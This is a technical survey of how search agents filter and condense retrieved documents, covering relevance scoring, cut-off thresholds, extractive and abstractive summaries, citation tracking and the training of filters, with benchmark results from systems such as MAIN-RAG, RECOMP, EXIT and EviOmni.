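QREF's filter has no separate message for failure. If it keeps nothing, it returns an empty list, whatever the cause. The search engine may have found no pages, in which case the agent should probably loosen its query. The filter may have judged every page irrelevant, in which case the agent should change the query's direction. The filter may also have dropped useful results as redundant, since its prompt tells it to discard repetition, and then the agent can move on.

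Such empty results are common. Chen and colleagues tested QREF with two search agents on four question sets and counted the queries that had no results left after filtering. With the final version of their query rewriter, the share ranged from 24% to 51%.

An explicit "not found" means that the filter read the documents and did not find the answer. D2Plan's filter also describes what the documents were about. These descriptions can help the reasoner work out why a search failed, but they can also mislead it. In the dog-walking run, the misguided second query took its terms from the filter's summaries of the rejected passages. The reasoner recovered only when it revised its plan, merging the first two sub-questions and searching for a synonym of "leash", a word it supplied itself. The filter then returned the fact that a leash is also called a lead.

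InfoFlow's filter can also suggest new queries. But it does not receive a list of earlier searches, so it may suggest a query that has already failed.

D2Plan puts its verdict in a separate field, so a simple program can read it and count failed searches. InfoFlow's filter reports failure in prose, so a program needs another model to recognize it reliably.

D2Plan's prompt instructs the filter to return "yes" if any document contains information that can help answer the sub-question, so a "yes" doesn't necessarily mean that the documents contain the full answer. But a "yes" ends the search for that sub-question. If the answer depends on two facts and the filter finds only one, the search can stop too early unless the reasoner notices the gap.

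The reasoner may also guess after a correct "no" from the filter. The Lisenbee question is how far his place of death is from Nashville. After finding that he died in Clarksville, D2Plan searched twice for the distance, and both times the filter correctly reported that the passages did not give it. The number was missing from the collection's copy of the Clarksville article, which described the city only as "northwest of Nashville". The reasoner had one search left and could also have revised its plan. Instead, it answered "95 miles" without indicating that this was a guess. The correct distance is 45 miles.

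### Filtering the output of other tools

Agents also receive long texts other than search results. *DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao et al., 2026) describes a research system whose reasoner can choose among thousands of tools, including web search and page browsing. A second model condenses the tools' output before the reasoner reads it. The reasoner has to search for new tools when it needs them, and the second model also shortens their instructions. The same model carries out history compaction when the reasoner triggers it.

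Unlike the filters above, DeepAgent's second model condenses output only when necessary. Results that are already concise go straight to the reasoner, so the second model cannot introduce errors into them. But condensed and original results reach the reasoner between the same markers, with no label marking which ones the second model condensed.

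## How the filter judges relevance

A filter can apply three tests to decide which documents to keep. A document is relevant if it is on the topic of the question, and useful if reading it makes a correct answer more likely. A set of documents is sufficient if it contains everything needed to answer the question.

### Relevance, usefulness and sufficiency

Take the MuSiQue question from the first section, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles, a Northern Irish paramilitary, died in Belfast, so the answer is the pound sterling. Suppose a search returns three passages, invented for illustration. One describes Giles's time in prison, one mentions that he died in Belfast, and one is about the sterling banknotes of Northern Ireland.

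The prison passage is relevant but doesn't help answer the question. The Belfast and banknote passages answer it only in combination. The Belfast passage supplies the first hop, but it doesn't mention money, so a filter looking for a currency may reject it. The banknote passage doesn't mention Giles, and only a reader who already knows about Belfast can see why it matters. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) makes the general point that in multi-hop search, a document's usefulness may emerge only after the agent has found an intermediate fact.

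Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define usefulness by its effect on a particular model. For a model $L$, a question $q$ and a passage $d$, it is

$$u(d;L,q)=\text{Acc}(L(q,d))-\text{Acc}(L(q,\varnothing)),$$

the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy with no passage. A model that knows which currency Belfast uses gains from the Belfast passage and nothing from the banknotes. For a model that knows neither fact, each passage alone may score zero, although the two together give the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) describes the alternative, which is to choose the set of documents that helps most as a whole.

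### One document at a time or all together

A filter can judge each document in a separate run or read them all in one prompt. Separate runs can happen in parallel, and no document affects how another is judged. But a filter that reads only the banknote passage cannot learn where Giles died. Reading all the documents together lets the filter connect passages and spot duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on six question sets, using four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They first worked out which of the top 20 passages raised each model's accuracy, then had the model try to pick them out. They scored the picks by F1, which combines precision (the share of picked passages that were right) with recall (the share of right passages that the model picked). Joint judging scored between 48.4% and 53.2% overall, and separate judging between 38.8% and 45.9%. For the two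 largest models, the gap exceeded 22 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a multi-hop set. (The published table gives identical scores for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so one of those columns is probably wrong.)

Writing a draft answer before judging raised the scores for separate judging by 1.5 to 5.7 points and those for joint judging by at most 1.4 points.

The filter can return a yes or no for each document, a list of documents to keep, or a score. With the first two, the model decides how much evidence is enough, while a score lets the designer set the cut-off. The model can produce a score by writing a number. *AuthorityBench* (2026) contains two prompts for this, both of which show the model all the documents and use a scale from 0 to 9. In one, the model rates relevance to the question, and in the other it also considers whether a passage is useful for generating a correct answer.

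### MAIN-RAG's scores and threshold

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIN-RAG*, calculate the score from the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word. Their system has three agents, all running the same model without extra training. The first answers the question once for each document, using only that document. The second, the judge, reads the document, the question and this draft answer. It replies "Yes" if the document gives specific information for answering and the draft answers the question from it. The document's score is

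$$r_i=\log p(\text{Yes})-\log p(\text{No}).$$

A score of 0 means the two replies are equally likely, and a score of 2.2 means "Yes" is nine times as likely as "No". The third agent answers from the documents that remain, with the highest-scoring one first. For 20 documents, the whole process takes 41 model runs.

Scores run high for some questions and low for others, so the system sets a new threshold for each question. With $N$ documents, the threshold is their average score:

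$$\tau_q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad \text{keep } d_i \text{ if } r_i\ge\tau_q-n\sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $n$ is a setting that loosens the threshold. By default $n$ is 0, so the threshold is the average score. At least one document always reaches the average, so the filter can never return an empty result. Unless all the scores are equal, it also drops at least one document, even if all 20 are useful.

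Chang, Jiang and colleagues compared the system with ordinary RAG on trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions about obscure subjects (PopQA), science exams (ARC-Challenge) and questions that need long answers (ASQA).

| Model and method | TriviaQA | PopQA | ARC-Challenge | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unfiltered | 69.4 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 32.4 |
| Mistral-7B, MAIN-RAG | 71.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 35.7 |
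| Llama-3-8B, unfiltered | 73.1 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MAIN-RAG | 74.1 | 64.0 | 61.9 | 39.2 |

The gains range from 1.0 to 6.3 points, but not all of them come from removing documents. With $n=1.5$, the filter keeps at least two thirds of the documents, yet Mistral-7B scored 58.4 on PopQA. With the default threshold and the lowest-scoring document first, it scored 53.5, which is worse than without a filter. The order of the documents therefore seems to have mattered more than the filtering on PopQA. On ARC-Challenge, however, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 61.9 to 57.2 when $n$ rose to 1.5.

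The paper's sample cases include a question about the occupation of Andreas Rüdiger, a German philosopher born in 1673. The filter kept a passage about him, but also one about the footballer Antonio Rüdiger, and the model answered "footballer". The average score was 0.41, where zero means even odds. The other sample cases with averages near zero also ended in wrong answers, while those with very high or very low averages ended in correct ones. These are chosen examples, but they suggest that an average near zero could warn of a wrong answer.

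An independent test in *HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains. It ran MAIN-RAG on two sets of medical multiple-choice questions with four models. On MedQA, average accuracy was 69.7% with filtered documents, 69.1% with unfiltered documents and 71.0% with no documents. On MMLU-Med, the figures were 78.4%, 77.5% and 78.6%.

The main problem was the retrieved documents. A separate model that knew the correct answers judged 70% of the document sets retrieved for MedQA not useful. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which disease causes severe anaemia at birth. A passage linking a disease to severe anaemia is relevant, but it does not answer the question unless it also shows that the symptoms can be present at birth. Filtering reduced the share of useful sets from 30.0% to 28.5%.

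### Lenient and strict instructions

A filter that returns a list has no numerical threshold, so its prompt determines how strict it is. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) uses a lenient rule, "When in doubt, KEEP the document," and its filter lists only the documents to remove. If the question is about Terry Richardson's age, the filter keeps a document about him even if it lacks his birth date, but removes one about Tony Richardson.

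QREF's filter instead lists the documents to keep, and Chen and colleagues instruct it to discard anything "overly general" or "background-only". The filter would probably drop the Terry Richardson document. The stricter rule suits a system that searches more. In a sample of 300 runs, the search agent WebSailor sent about 25 queries per question, so background material would add up quickly, whereas FAIR-RAG stops after three rounds of up to four queries each.

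Even the lenient rule can remove needed evidence. FAIR-RAG's filter receives the original question but not the current query, and it may remove a document for having no information about any entity in the question. The banknote passage doesn't mention Giles, so the filter could remove it.

Aghajani Asl and colleagues had a larger model grade the filter's choices. F1 was 76.1% on TriviaQA and between 55.5% and 68.5% on three multi-hop sets. They attribute part of the problem to the filter removing useful documents, but when they examined 200 wrong final answers, they traced only three to the filter. Many of the filter's mistakes may have been harmless, or some omissions may have gone unnoticed because the analysis gave each wrong answer a single cause.

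FAIR-RAG has a separate agent judge whether the evidence is sufficient. This agent turns the question into a checklist of facts, compares it with all the evidence collected so far, and uses any missing facts to form new queries. Its verdicts were correct 72.0% to 83.2% of the time on the multi-hop sets, but only 54.4% on TriviaQA. Its mistakes caused 49 of the 200 wrong answers, far more than mistakes about relevance did. Often it had misread the evidence or ended the search too early.

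### What QREF's filter adds

Chen and colleagues tested QREF's filter and query rewriter separately, using WebSailor on 1,266 English questions from BrowseComp and 289 Chinese ones from BrowseComp-ZH. The filter was an eight-billion-parameter model with no special training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Added to WebSailor | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.82 | 19.03 |
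| Filter only | 13.51 | 15.22 |
| Query rewriter only | 12.88 | 22.84 |
| Both | 17.61 | 25.26 |

With the rewriter, the filter added 4.7 points in English and 2.4 in Chinese. Without it, the filter added 2.7 points in English but lowered the Chinese score by 3.8 points. The Chinese differences amount to 7 and 11 questions, so either could be due to chance. The English gain with the rewriter amounts to 60 questions, which is much more convincing.

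The filter may work better with the rewriter because it judges results partly by the current query, and WebSailor's own queries are often poor. Chen and colleagues found flaws in 47% of WebSailor's query batches, such as leaving out a detail that the agent already had.

### Choosing a cut-off

The question about Billy Giles also shows the effect a threshold can have. Suppose the search returns ten passages and the answer requires two of them. The scores below are invented for this example and use MAIN-RAG's scale. They come from a judge that sees only the original question.

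| Passage | Score | Cut-off 0 | Cut-off −1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Giles's death in Belfast (needed)** | 4.0 | kept | kept |
| Giles's time in prison | 2.5 | kept | kept |
| A television interview with Giles | 1.9 | kept | kept |
| The paramilitary group he joined | 1.2 | kept | kept |
| Bill Giles, a weather forecaster | 0.3 | kept | kept |
| The euro in the Republic of Ireland | −0.4 | dropped | kept |
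| Belfast's shipyards | −0.8 | dropped | kept |
| **Sterling banknotes in Northern Ireland (needed)** | −1.0 | dropped | kept |
| Roman coins | −3.2 | dropped | dropped |
| St Giles' Cathedral | −4.5 | dropped | dropped |

MAIN-RAG's default cut-off is the average score, which is 0 here. It keeps five passages but removes the banknote passage, so evidence recall is 50%. Setting $n$ to 0.5 lowers the cut-off to −1.22, which keeps both needed passages but also six others, and removes only two. A better score would help more than either cut-off. If the judge received the sub-question "What currency is used in Belfast?", the banknote passage would probably rank near the top.

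The best cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer requires a passage, $K$ the cost of keeping a passage it does not require, and $M$ the cost of dropping one it does. Keeping the passage is better when $(1-p)K<pM$, or

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}>\log\frac{K}{M}.$$

If dropping a needed passage is as bad as keeping an unneeded one, the cut-off is 0. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off is $\log(1/4)=-1.39$, and the filter keeps the first eight passages in the table.

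Dropping a needed passage usually does more harm than keeping a distractor, because the reasoner may ignore a distractor but cannot use a passage it never receives. It has to search again, and the filter may well reject the passage a second time if its instructions and the sub-question stay the same. An explicit "not found" lowers $M$, and misleading documents raise $K$.

The formula works only if the scores reflect real probabilities, and MAIN-RAG's scores apparently do not. For a question about what Arthur Wynne invented, the retrieved text named the crossword puzzle, yet the average score was −18.25, or odds of more than 80 million to one against relevance. Designers therefore have to set the cut-off by testing it on questions with known answers.

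*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (Knight, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests a filter for a chat assistant that retrieves passages from old conversations. The filter scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, with the cut-off set to keep about 90% of the helpful passages. A few helpful passages had very low scores, so the cut-off had to be low too, and the filter rejected only 96 of 1,192 passages. Most of the rejected passages would not have fitted into the context window anyway, so the filter changed the model's input for only one question out of 75 and cut input tokens by 0.1%.

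A much stricter cut-off saved 49% of the tokens but reduced the number of correct answers from 50 to 39 or 40. An intermediate one saved 26% and gave 52 correct answers, though Knight and colleagues tried many settings on the same questions, which makes a lucky result more likely. When they used vector similarity instead of shared words for the strict cut-off, the model answered 45 or 46 questions correctly with a similar saving, so the better score preserved more of the evidence.

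### Do relevance judgments predict better answers?

Even reliable judgments of relevance are a weak guide to whether a document will improve an answer. In *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) used human relevance ratings and measured how much retrieved documents improved Llama-3-8B's answers over its answers without documents. More relevant sets of documents helped more, but the correlation was small and shrank as the number of documents grew. They scored answers by their similarity to documents that people had rated as relevant, which should have favoured relevant documents.

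Choosing documents by relevance can lead to worse answers. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) combined one document containing the evidence with either four random documents or four retrieved ones, then looked at questions that the model answered correctly with only one of the two mixtures. Relevance scores always favoured the retrieved documents, but the random mixture led to the correct answer more often, probably because the retrieved documents acted as distractors. Measures of usefulness did better and correlated positively with correct answers.

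Usefulness is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. In the medical tests by Chang, Lee and colleagues, reranking a larger pool of documents raised the share of useful document sets on MedQA from 30.0% to 44.1%, but accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 69.9%. Rewriting the queries to look for evidence that distinguishes between the possible answers raised the share to 82.1% and accuracy to 75.0%. The models could already answer most of these questions without documents, which limited how much better evidence could help.

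Zhang and colleagues found that only about half of the passages that people had marked as evidence in Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, raised a given model's accuracy. Some passages did not help because the model could already answer correctly without them, and others because it failed to use them. On Natural Questions, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 64.1% with all 20 retrieved passages and 78.4% with only those that had individually helped it. A very good filter might therefore gain about 14 points, but selecting passages this way requires the correct answers, which a real filter does not have.

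The models also answered most accurately from passages that a stronger model had selected, not from those they selected themselves, even though a passage's usefulness differs from model to model. This favours a filter that is stronger than the reasoner, but many designs use a small model to filter passages for a large one.

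## How the filter condenses evidence

Once a filter has found useful text, it has to shorten it. Extractive condensing copies selected sentences, while abstractive condensing writes a new summary.

### One passage condensed both ways

Take this invented passage from a page titled "Orsen glassworks":

> Elias Varga took over the works from his uncle. He probably introduced blue glass in 1887, although no records from that year survive. The works employed forty people and closed in 1931.

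The sub-question is who introduced blue glass at Orsen. A filter that copies one sentence would choose the only one that mentions blue glass:

> He probably introduced blue glass in 1887, although no records from that year survive.

This keeps the date and the doubt about it, but the name is in the sentence before, so the reasoner cannot tell who "he" is. A summarizer might instead write:

> Elias Varga introduced blue glass at the Orsen glassworks.

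This answers the sub-question but omits the word "probably", so the reasoner will treat a guess as a fact. It also omits the date, so the agent must search for it again if a later step depends on whether Orsen had blue glass before a rival did.

A longer extract or a more careful summary would have prevented these losses. The systems below differ mainly in how they try to prevent them.

### Sentence selection in RECOMP and EXIT

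RECOMP's sentence selector, from 2023, splits the five retrieved documents into sentences and scores each one by the inner product of its vector and the question's vector. It keeps the highest-scoring sentence for Natural Questions and TriviaQA and the top two for HotpotQA.

Because the selector scores each sentence alone, it cannot use earlier sentences to identify who "he" is. Xu and colleagues partly made up for this by putting the Wikipedia page's title before every sentence. The title would supply the missing name on a page about Varga, but not on the page about the glassworks.

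Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *EXIT*, had the filter read the whole document before judging each sentence. A model with two billion parameters receives the question, the document and one sentence from it, and predicts "Yes" or "No". The sentence's score is

$$r=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}.$$

EXIT keeps every sentence that scores above 0.5, in the original order. MAIN-RAG scores whole documents by comparing the same two probabilities, and its score of 0 corresponds to 0.5 in EXIT.

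Reading the whole document helps EXIT recognize that "he" is Varga, but the reasoner receives only the selected sentences, so it gets the name only if EXIT also selects the sentence that contains it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that removing sentences can leave the remaining text incoherent. Even so, giving EXIT the whole document raised exact match on HotpotQA from 30.4% to 31.6%.

With five documents, EXIT kept about 31% of the tokens, and models answered better from the shorter text than from the full documents. Averaged over four question sets, exact match rose from 34.4% to 37.9% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama reader and from 38.8% to 42.5% for a 70-billion-parameter one. More than half of the smaller model's gain came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its score rose from 16.1% to 24.2%. *EnComp* (2026) criticizes EXIT for using a lot of computation and compressing the text only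 modestly.

### RECOMP's summarizer and the empty summary

RECOMP's other compressor reads the question and all five documents together and writes a summary. Xu and colleagues trained it to imitate summaries by GPT-3.5. The table shows the answering model's exact-match score with each compressor and, in brackets, the average number of tokens from the documents.

| Text given to the model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
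|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 22.0 (0) | 49.3 (0) | 17.8 (0) |
| Five full documents | 39.4 (660) | 62.4 (677) | 32.8 (684) |
| Selected sentences | 36.6 (37) | 59.0 (38) | 30.4 (75) |
| Summary | 37.0 (36) | 58.7 (32) | 28.2 (64) |

The condensed texts were 5% to 11% as long as the documents and preserved 69% to 86% of the gain from retrieval. Most of the loss came from poor selection. A selector that knew the correct answers and chose the best single sentence reached 60.2% on Natural Questions with 34 tokens. That figure is somewhat inflated, because a sentence counted as the best even if it led to the right answer by luck.

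The summarizer can also return nothing. For each training question, Xu and colleagues compared the model's answer when given GPT-3.5's summary with its answer when given no documents. If the summary made the answer worse, they replaced the summary with an empty text. Empty texts made up 25% of the training examples for Natural Questions, 16% for TriviaQA and 4% for HotpotQA. The HotpotQA share is low partly because they used only questions whose answers were in the retrieved documents.

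An empty summary therefore means that the answering model would probably do better from memory, not that the information wasn't found. A search agent can't use it to decide whether to search again. That prediction may also be wrong for a reasoner with different knowledge.

Xu and colleagues read 30 of the summarizer's non-empty summaries for each question set. The passages fully supported 80% of them on Natural Questions, 83% on TriviaQA and 67% on HotpotQA. One question asked when episode 12 of a cartoon's second season would come out. The passages gave December 2017 as the season's North American release date, and the summary gave it as the date of episode 12, which is plausible but not stated in any passage. On HotpotQA, the instructions for GPT-3.5 asked for a chain of reasoning that answers the question, which may have encouraged unsupported statements.

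### EviOmni's reasoning before extraction

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that filters lose evidence because they write it down before they have understood the passages. Their filter, EviOmni, reasons first. Zhao and colleagues published the work in the Findings of the ACL conference in July 2026. In a search agent, the filter works as follows:

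1. It receives the retrieved passages, the original question, the agent's latest reasoning and the current query.
2. It writes notes on what the question asks for and on which parts of each passage could help answer it.
3. It writes the evidence as a short text, using the notes and the passages.
4. The program stops the filter there, discards the notes and gives the reasoner only the evidence.

Zhao and colleagues call the third step extraction, but their prompt asks for "a coherent narrative", so EviOmni is really a summarizer.

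To test whether the notes help, Zhao and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write notes, evidence and answers for 1,000 Natural Questions examples, and kept about 620 with correct answers. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write notes and then evidence, and another to write only the evidence. The test included only questions whose answers appeared in the passages, and both copies had the same length limit.

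| Share of texts containing the answer | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without prior notes | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Evidence after notes | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| The notes themselves | 77.3% | 71.5% |

The gain was larger on HotpotQA, although neither copy had trained on it. But reasoning in notes did not always help. While 14.5% of the HotpotQA answers appeared only in the evidence written after notes, 7.3% appeared only in the evidence written without them. The measure also checks only for the words of the answer, so it can count evidence as a success when the filter worked out the answer in its notes and left out the facts that support it.

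Zhao and colleagues then trained EviOmni by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and short evidence. The next table compares the finished filter's exact match scores with those of FILCO and an ordinary prompt to think step by step about the documents.

| Test and model size | All passages | FILCO | Step-by-step prompt | EviOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 1.5B | 42.0 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 41.1 |
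| HotpotQA, 1.5B | 19.2 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 1.5B | 32.4 | 27.5 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| MuSiQue, 1.5B | 11.8 | 8.4 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| Natural Questions, 7B | 48.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| HotpotQA, 7B | 25.8 | 25.3 | 27.3 | 28.0 |

EviOmni lost a little accuracy on single-hop questions and gained some on multi-hop ones, with evidence 16 to 97 times shorter than the passages. The multi-hop gains may come more from reasoning than from shorter text, though. Zhao and colleagues had trained the answering model to answer directly, so when it received all the passages, no model reasoned before it answered. The step-by-step prompt alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain on MuSiQue. That prompt also asks for an answer, which the answering model could copy.

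A test with Search-R1 is fairer, because that agent does its own reasoning. EviOmni's main benefit there was cutting the retrieved text to about a ninth of its length while accuracy stayed about the same. Average exact match over five question sets rose from 36.3% to 37.4% with a seven-billion-parameter agent and from 39.7% to 39.9% with a 32-billion-parameter one. With 500 questions per set, the smaller agent gained 27 correct answers out of 2,500 and the larger gained four.

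A filter's reasoning can also add guesses to the evidence. When asked which award a book based on the article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" was a finalist for, EviOmni correctly reported that the passages did not name the award, but added that such articles are commonly nominated for awards "like the National Magazine Award". The correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize. Zhao and colleagues present this case as a success because the filter identified the missing information, but a reasoner could easily have taken the suggestion as evidence.

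### Joining facts and checking them

Suppose the agent needs the birthplace of whoever introduced blue glass at Orsen, and another document contains the sentence "Elias Varga was born in Szeged." An extract must include three sentences from two documents, and the reasoner has to connect them. A summary can combine them into one: "Elias Varga, who probably introduced blue glass at Orsen in 1887, was born in Szeged." The main argument for summaries in multi-hop search is that they are shorter and leave the reasoner less to work out.

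The summary also hides the assumption that both documents are about the same man. If there were two people called Elias Varga, the summary would be false even though each half came from a document. An extract shows that the facts come from separate sentences, so the reasoner may detect the problem.

*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared both forms on HotpotQA by changing only the condensing step of a system that searches up to four times. In the paper's own version, a language model reads a numbered list of sentences with document titles and returns only the numbers of the sentences to copy.

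| Condensing method | Exact match | Share of text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 100% |
| Sentence numbers | 43.3 | 35% |
| RECOMP's sentence selector | 41.4 | 49% |
| Summary by a general language model | 36.9 | 38% |
| RECOMP's summarizer | 34.9 | 19% |

Both kinds of extract did better than the full text, and both kinds of summary did worse. Length does not explain this, because the general model's summaries were slightly longer than the extracts made from sentence numbers.

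Other tests favored summarizing over extracting. When Hwang and colleagues tested RECOMP's compressors with the smaller Llama model, the summarizer averaged 34.1% and the sentence selector 31.4%. *BRIEF-Pro* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a summarizer for long multi-hop contexts. With a 70-billion-parameter reader, it compressed the source 32-fold and gave 4.67% better results on average than LongLLMLingua, which compressed it only nine-fold. But LongLLMLingua deletes individual tokens, which can break up names and facts, so this comparison is little evidence about extracts made of whole sentences. The quality of the compressor seems to matter at least as much as whether it copies or rewrites.

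Extracts have a clearer advantage in faithfulness. *EffComp* (2026) used three small commercial language models to judge whether HotpotQA documents supported the condensed text. They judged the text not fully supported in 53% of cases for RECOMP's summarizer, 34% for CompAct, another summarizer, and 25% for EffComp's own extractive method. Since an extract copies its words from the source, 25% is surprisingly high. Some of those cases are probably judging errors, and in others the selected words may have changed meaning out of context.

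Stronger models also make mistakes when they summarize. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models with human-written ones. Human raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues describe altered quantities, reversed causes and reordered events as errors that are hard to detect. The models wrote general summaries of long or difficult material, so a filter that condenses five short passages for one query may make fewer mistakes.

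### Summaries that keep their sources

A citation is useful only if it leads back to a document. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) had a seven-billion-parameter model answer ASQA questions from condensed text and cite its sources. An automatic evaluator checked whether the cited text supported the answers. With summaries from a RECOMP-style compressor, citation precision was 0.86 when checked against the summary but only 0.12 against the retrieved sentences. Extracts scored 0.49, close to the 0.51 for full documents.

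Mody calls this attribution laundering, in which agreement with a summary is mistaken for support from the original sources. The figure of 0.12 may exaggerate the problem. The summaries carried no source identifiers, so the program had to search for matches, and it accepted a match only if a single sentence supported a whole unit of the summary. The sentence about Varga's birthplace would fail this test even if it were true, because it combines information from two documents. Nor did people check the evaluator's judgments.

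The filter can avoid this search by recording its sources as it writes. If A1 and A2 are the first two sentences of the glassworks passage and B1 is the sentence about Szeged, the summary could read:

> Elias Varga probably introduced blue glass at Orsen in 1887 (A1, A2). He was born in Szeged (B1).

The first claim needs both identifiers, because A1 gives the name and A2 gives the rest. A stricter format would add a short quotation, such as "probably introduced blue glass in 1887" from A2. The quotation preserves "probably" even if the summary drops it. But quotations use tokens, and a model or a person must still judge whether A1, A2 and B1 are about the same man.

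Mody tested a simpler design that groups nearly identical sentences, keeps the most relevant sentence in each group verbatim and cites the whole group. This removes repetition without hiding how many sources agree. The design clearly improved citation precision over ordinary extraction in only one of eight settings.

### Compression ratios and length budgets

The compression ratio is the length of the retrieved text divided by the length of the condensed text. RECOMP's summarizer reduced 660 tokens to 36 on Natural Questions, a ratio of about 18. Some papers instead report the share of the text that remains, here 5.5%.

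A high ratio does not show that a filter works well. On MuSiQue, FILCO had a ratio of 67.5 and lowered accuracy, while EviOmni had a ratio of 96.6 and raised it. The ratio also depends on how much text the retriever returns. On HotpotQA, EXIT kept 31% of the text from five documents but 13% from 30, probably because the lower-ranked documents contained less useful text. The ratio doesn't count text that a filter writes and then discards, such as EviOmni's notes.

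Some filters have a fixed length budget, such as the one or two sentences that RECOMP's selector keeps. One sentence may be enough to identify who discovered titanium, but not to compare the birthdays of four chemists. If none of the documents is relevant, a filter that must keep two sentences will send two irrelevant sentences to the reasoning model. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, exact match was 29.4% with two sentences, 30.2% with four and 31.6% when EXIT chose the number itself. EXIT's selections averaged 195 tokens, compared with 167 for four sentences, so the extra text may explain part of the gain.

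Tight length limits do the most harm when an answer has several parts. ASQA's questions are ambiguous, so a full answer covers more than one interpretation. In Mody's tests, accuracy on these questions fell from 34% with the full text to 32% with extracts half as long, 26% at a quarter of the length and 15% at a twentieth.

A summarizer may also write far less than its length limit allows. Mody let the RECOMP-style summarizer write between 5% and 50% of the length of research papers that averaged 4,672 tokens. At every limit, it wrote only about 1.5% of the paper's length, or some 60 tokens, so raising the limit would not have recovered anything it left out.

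Filters that adapt the length of their output to the question avoid some of these problems. *AttnComp* (2025) reports that its adaptive method raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by an average of 3.3 points over uncompressed text. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 8.8 points higher than Provence, a method that selects sentences. A fixed length limit should do less harm in a search agent, where each query is usually for one fact, than in a system that searches once and must fit the evidence for every hop into the same few sentences.

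## How filters are trained

Question datasets include answers, and some mark the supporting passages, but none shows what a filter should return for each query an agent sends. Older filters therefore learned from rough substitutes. Zhao and colleagues describe two: checking whether a text contains the exact answer, and counting the words it shares with the answer. Both would rate the passage about Billy Giles's death in Belfast as useless, because it does not mention the answer, the pound sterling. Newer filters learn by imitating a stronger model, from rewards, or from both.

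### Learning from successful runs

D2Plan trained its filter by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. Luo and colleagues prompted Qwen-Max, a large commercial model, to act as both the reasoner and the filter on questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They kept a run only if the final answer exactly matched the reference and the teacher had searched at least once, which excluded runs answered purely from memory. The 4,000 runs they kept contained 11,255 examples for the filter, each pairing a sub-question and its passages with the verdict and text the teacher returned.

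The small model then learns from these examples by supervised fine-tuning. If $q$ is the sub-question, $D$ the passages and $f$ the teacher's output, training adjusts the filter's parameters $\phi$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\sum_{(q,D,f)}\log P_\phi(f\mid q,D).$$

This makes every output in the training set more likely, good or bad, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

Xue and colleagues used GPT-4 as the teacher and also kept only runs with correct answers. They added a separate model to check whether the documents entail each extract (that is, whether the extract must be true if the documents are). This check could have caught D2Plan's statement about titanium in the Basibasy mine if no passage supported it.

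Both groups compared the trained filter with the same model before training and with the teacher. Xue and colleagues used a filter the same size as the reasoner and measured average exact match on seven question sets. The D2Plan figures are for a seven-billion-parameter filter on FRAMES, where a model did the grading.

| Filter | Xue and colleagues, 7B | Xue and colleagues, 3B | D2Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
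| Small model, untrained | 29.2 | 24.5 | 26.7 |
| Small model, trained | 32.2 | 26.6 | 29.5 |
| Teacher | 33.2 | 28.7 | 32.2 |

Training closed between half and three quarters of the gap to the teacher. D2Plan's gain was 23 of the 824 questions. Its trained filter did about as well as an untrained 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 28.9%.

### What a correct answer does not check

A run can succeed despite a poor extract. Suppose that, for the question about the Basibasy mine, the teacher had extracted only "Titanium was discovered in 1791", leaving out William Gregor, whose birthday the reasoner has to find. The teacher also acts as the reasoner, and it may be able to name titanium's discoverer without the extract. It could then look up Gregor's birthday and answer "Christmas", and the incomplete extract would become a training example. A small reasoner that couldn't supply Gregor's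 name itself would need it in the extract.

The entailment check would not remove this extract, because the document supports everything in it. The check detects false evidence but not omissions. HotpotQA, which supplied 1,600 of D2Plan's 4,000 runs, marks the supporting sentences, so researchers could look for omissions there by comparing the extracts with those sentences.

Selecting by the final answer also throws away good extracts if the reasoner made a mistake later, and it skews the examples of "not found" verdicts. D2Plan discards a run if the search still fails after the plan has been revised, so its filter learned such verdicts only from runs that later recovered. Its training data included no complete runs on questions that the collection could not answer.

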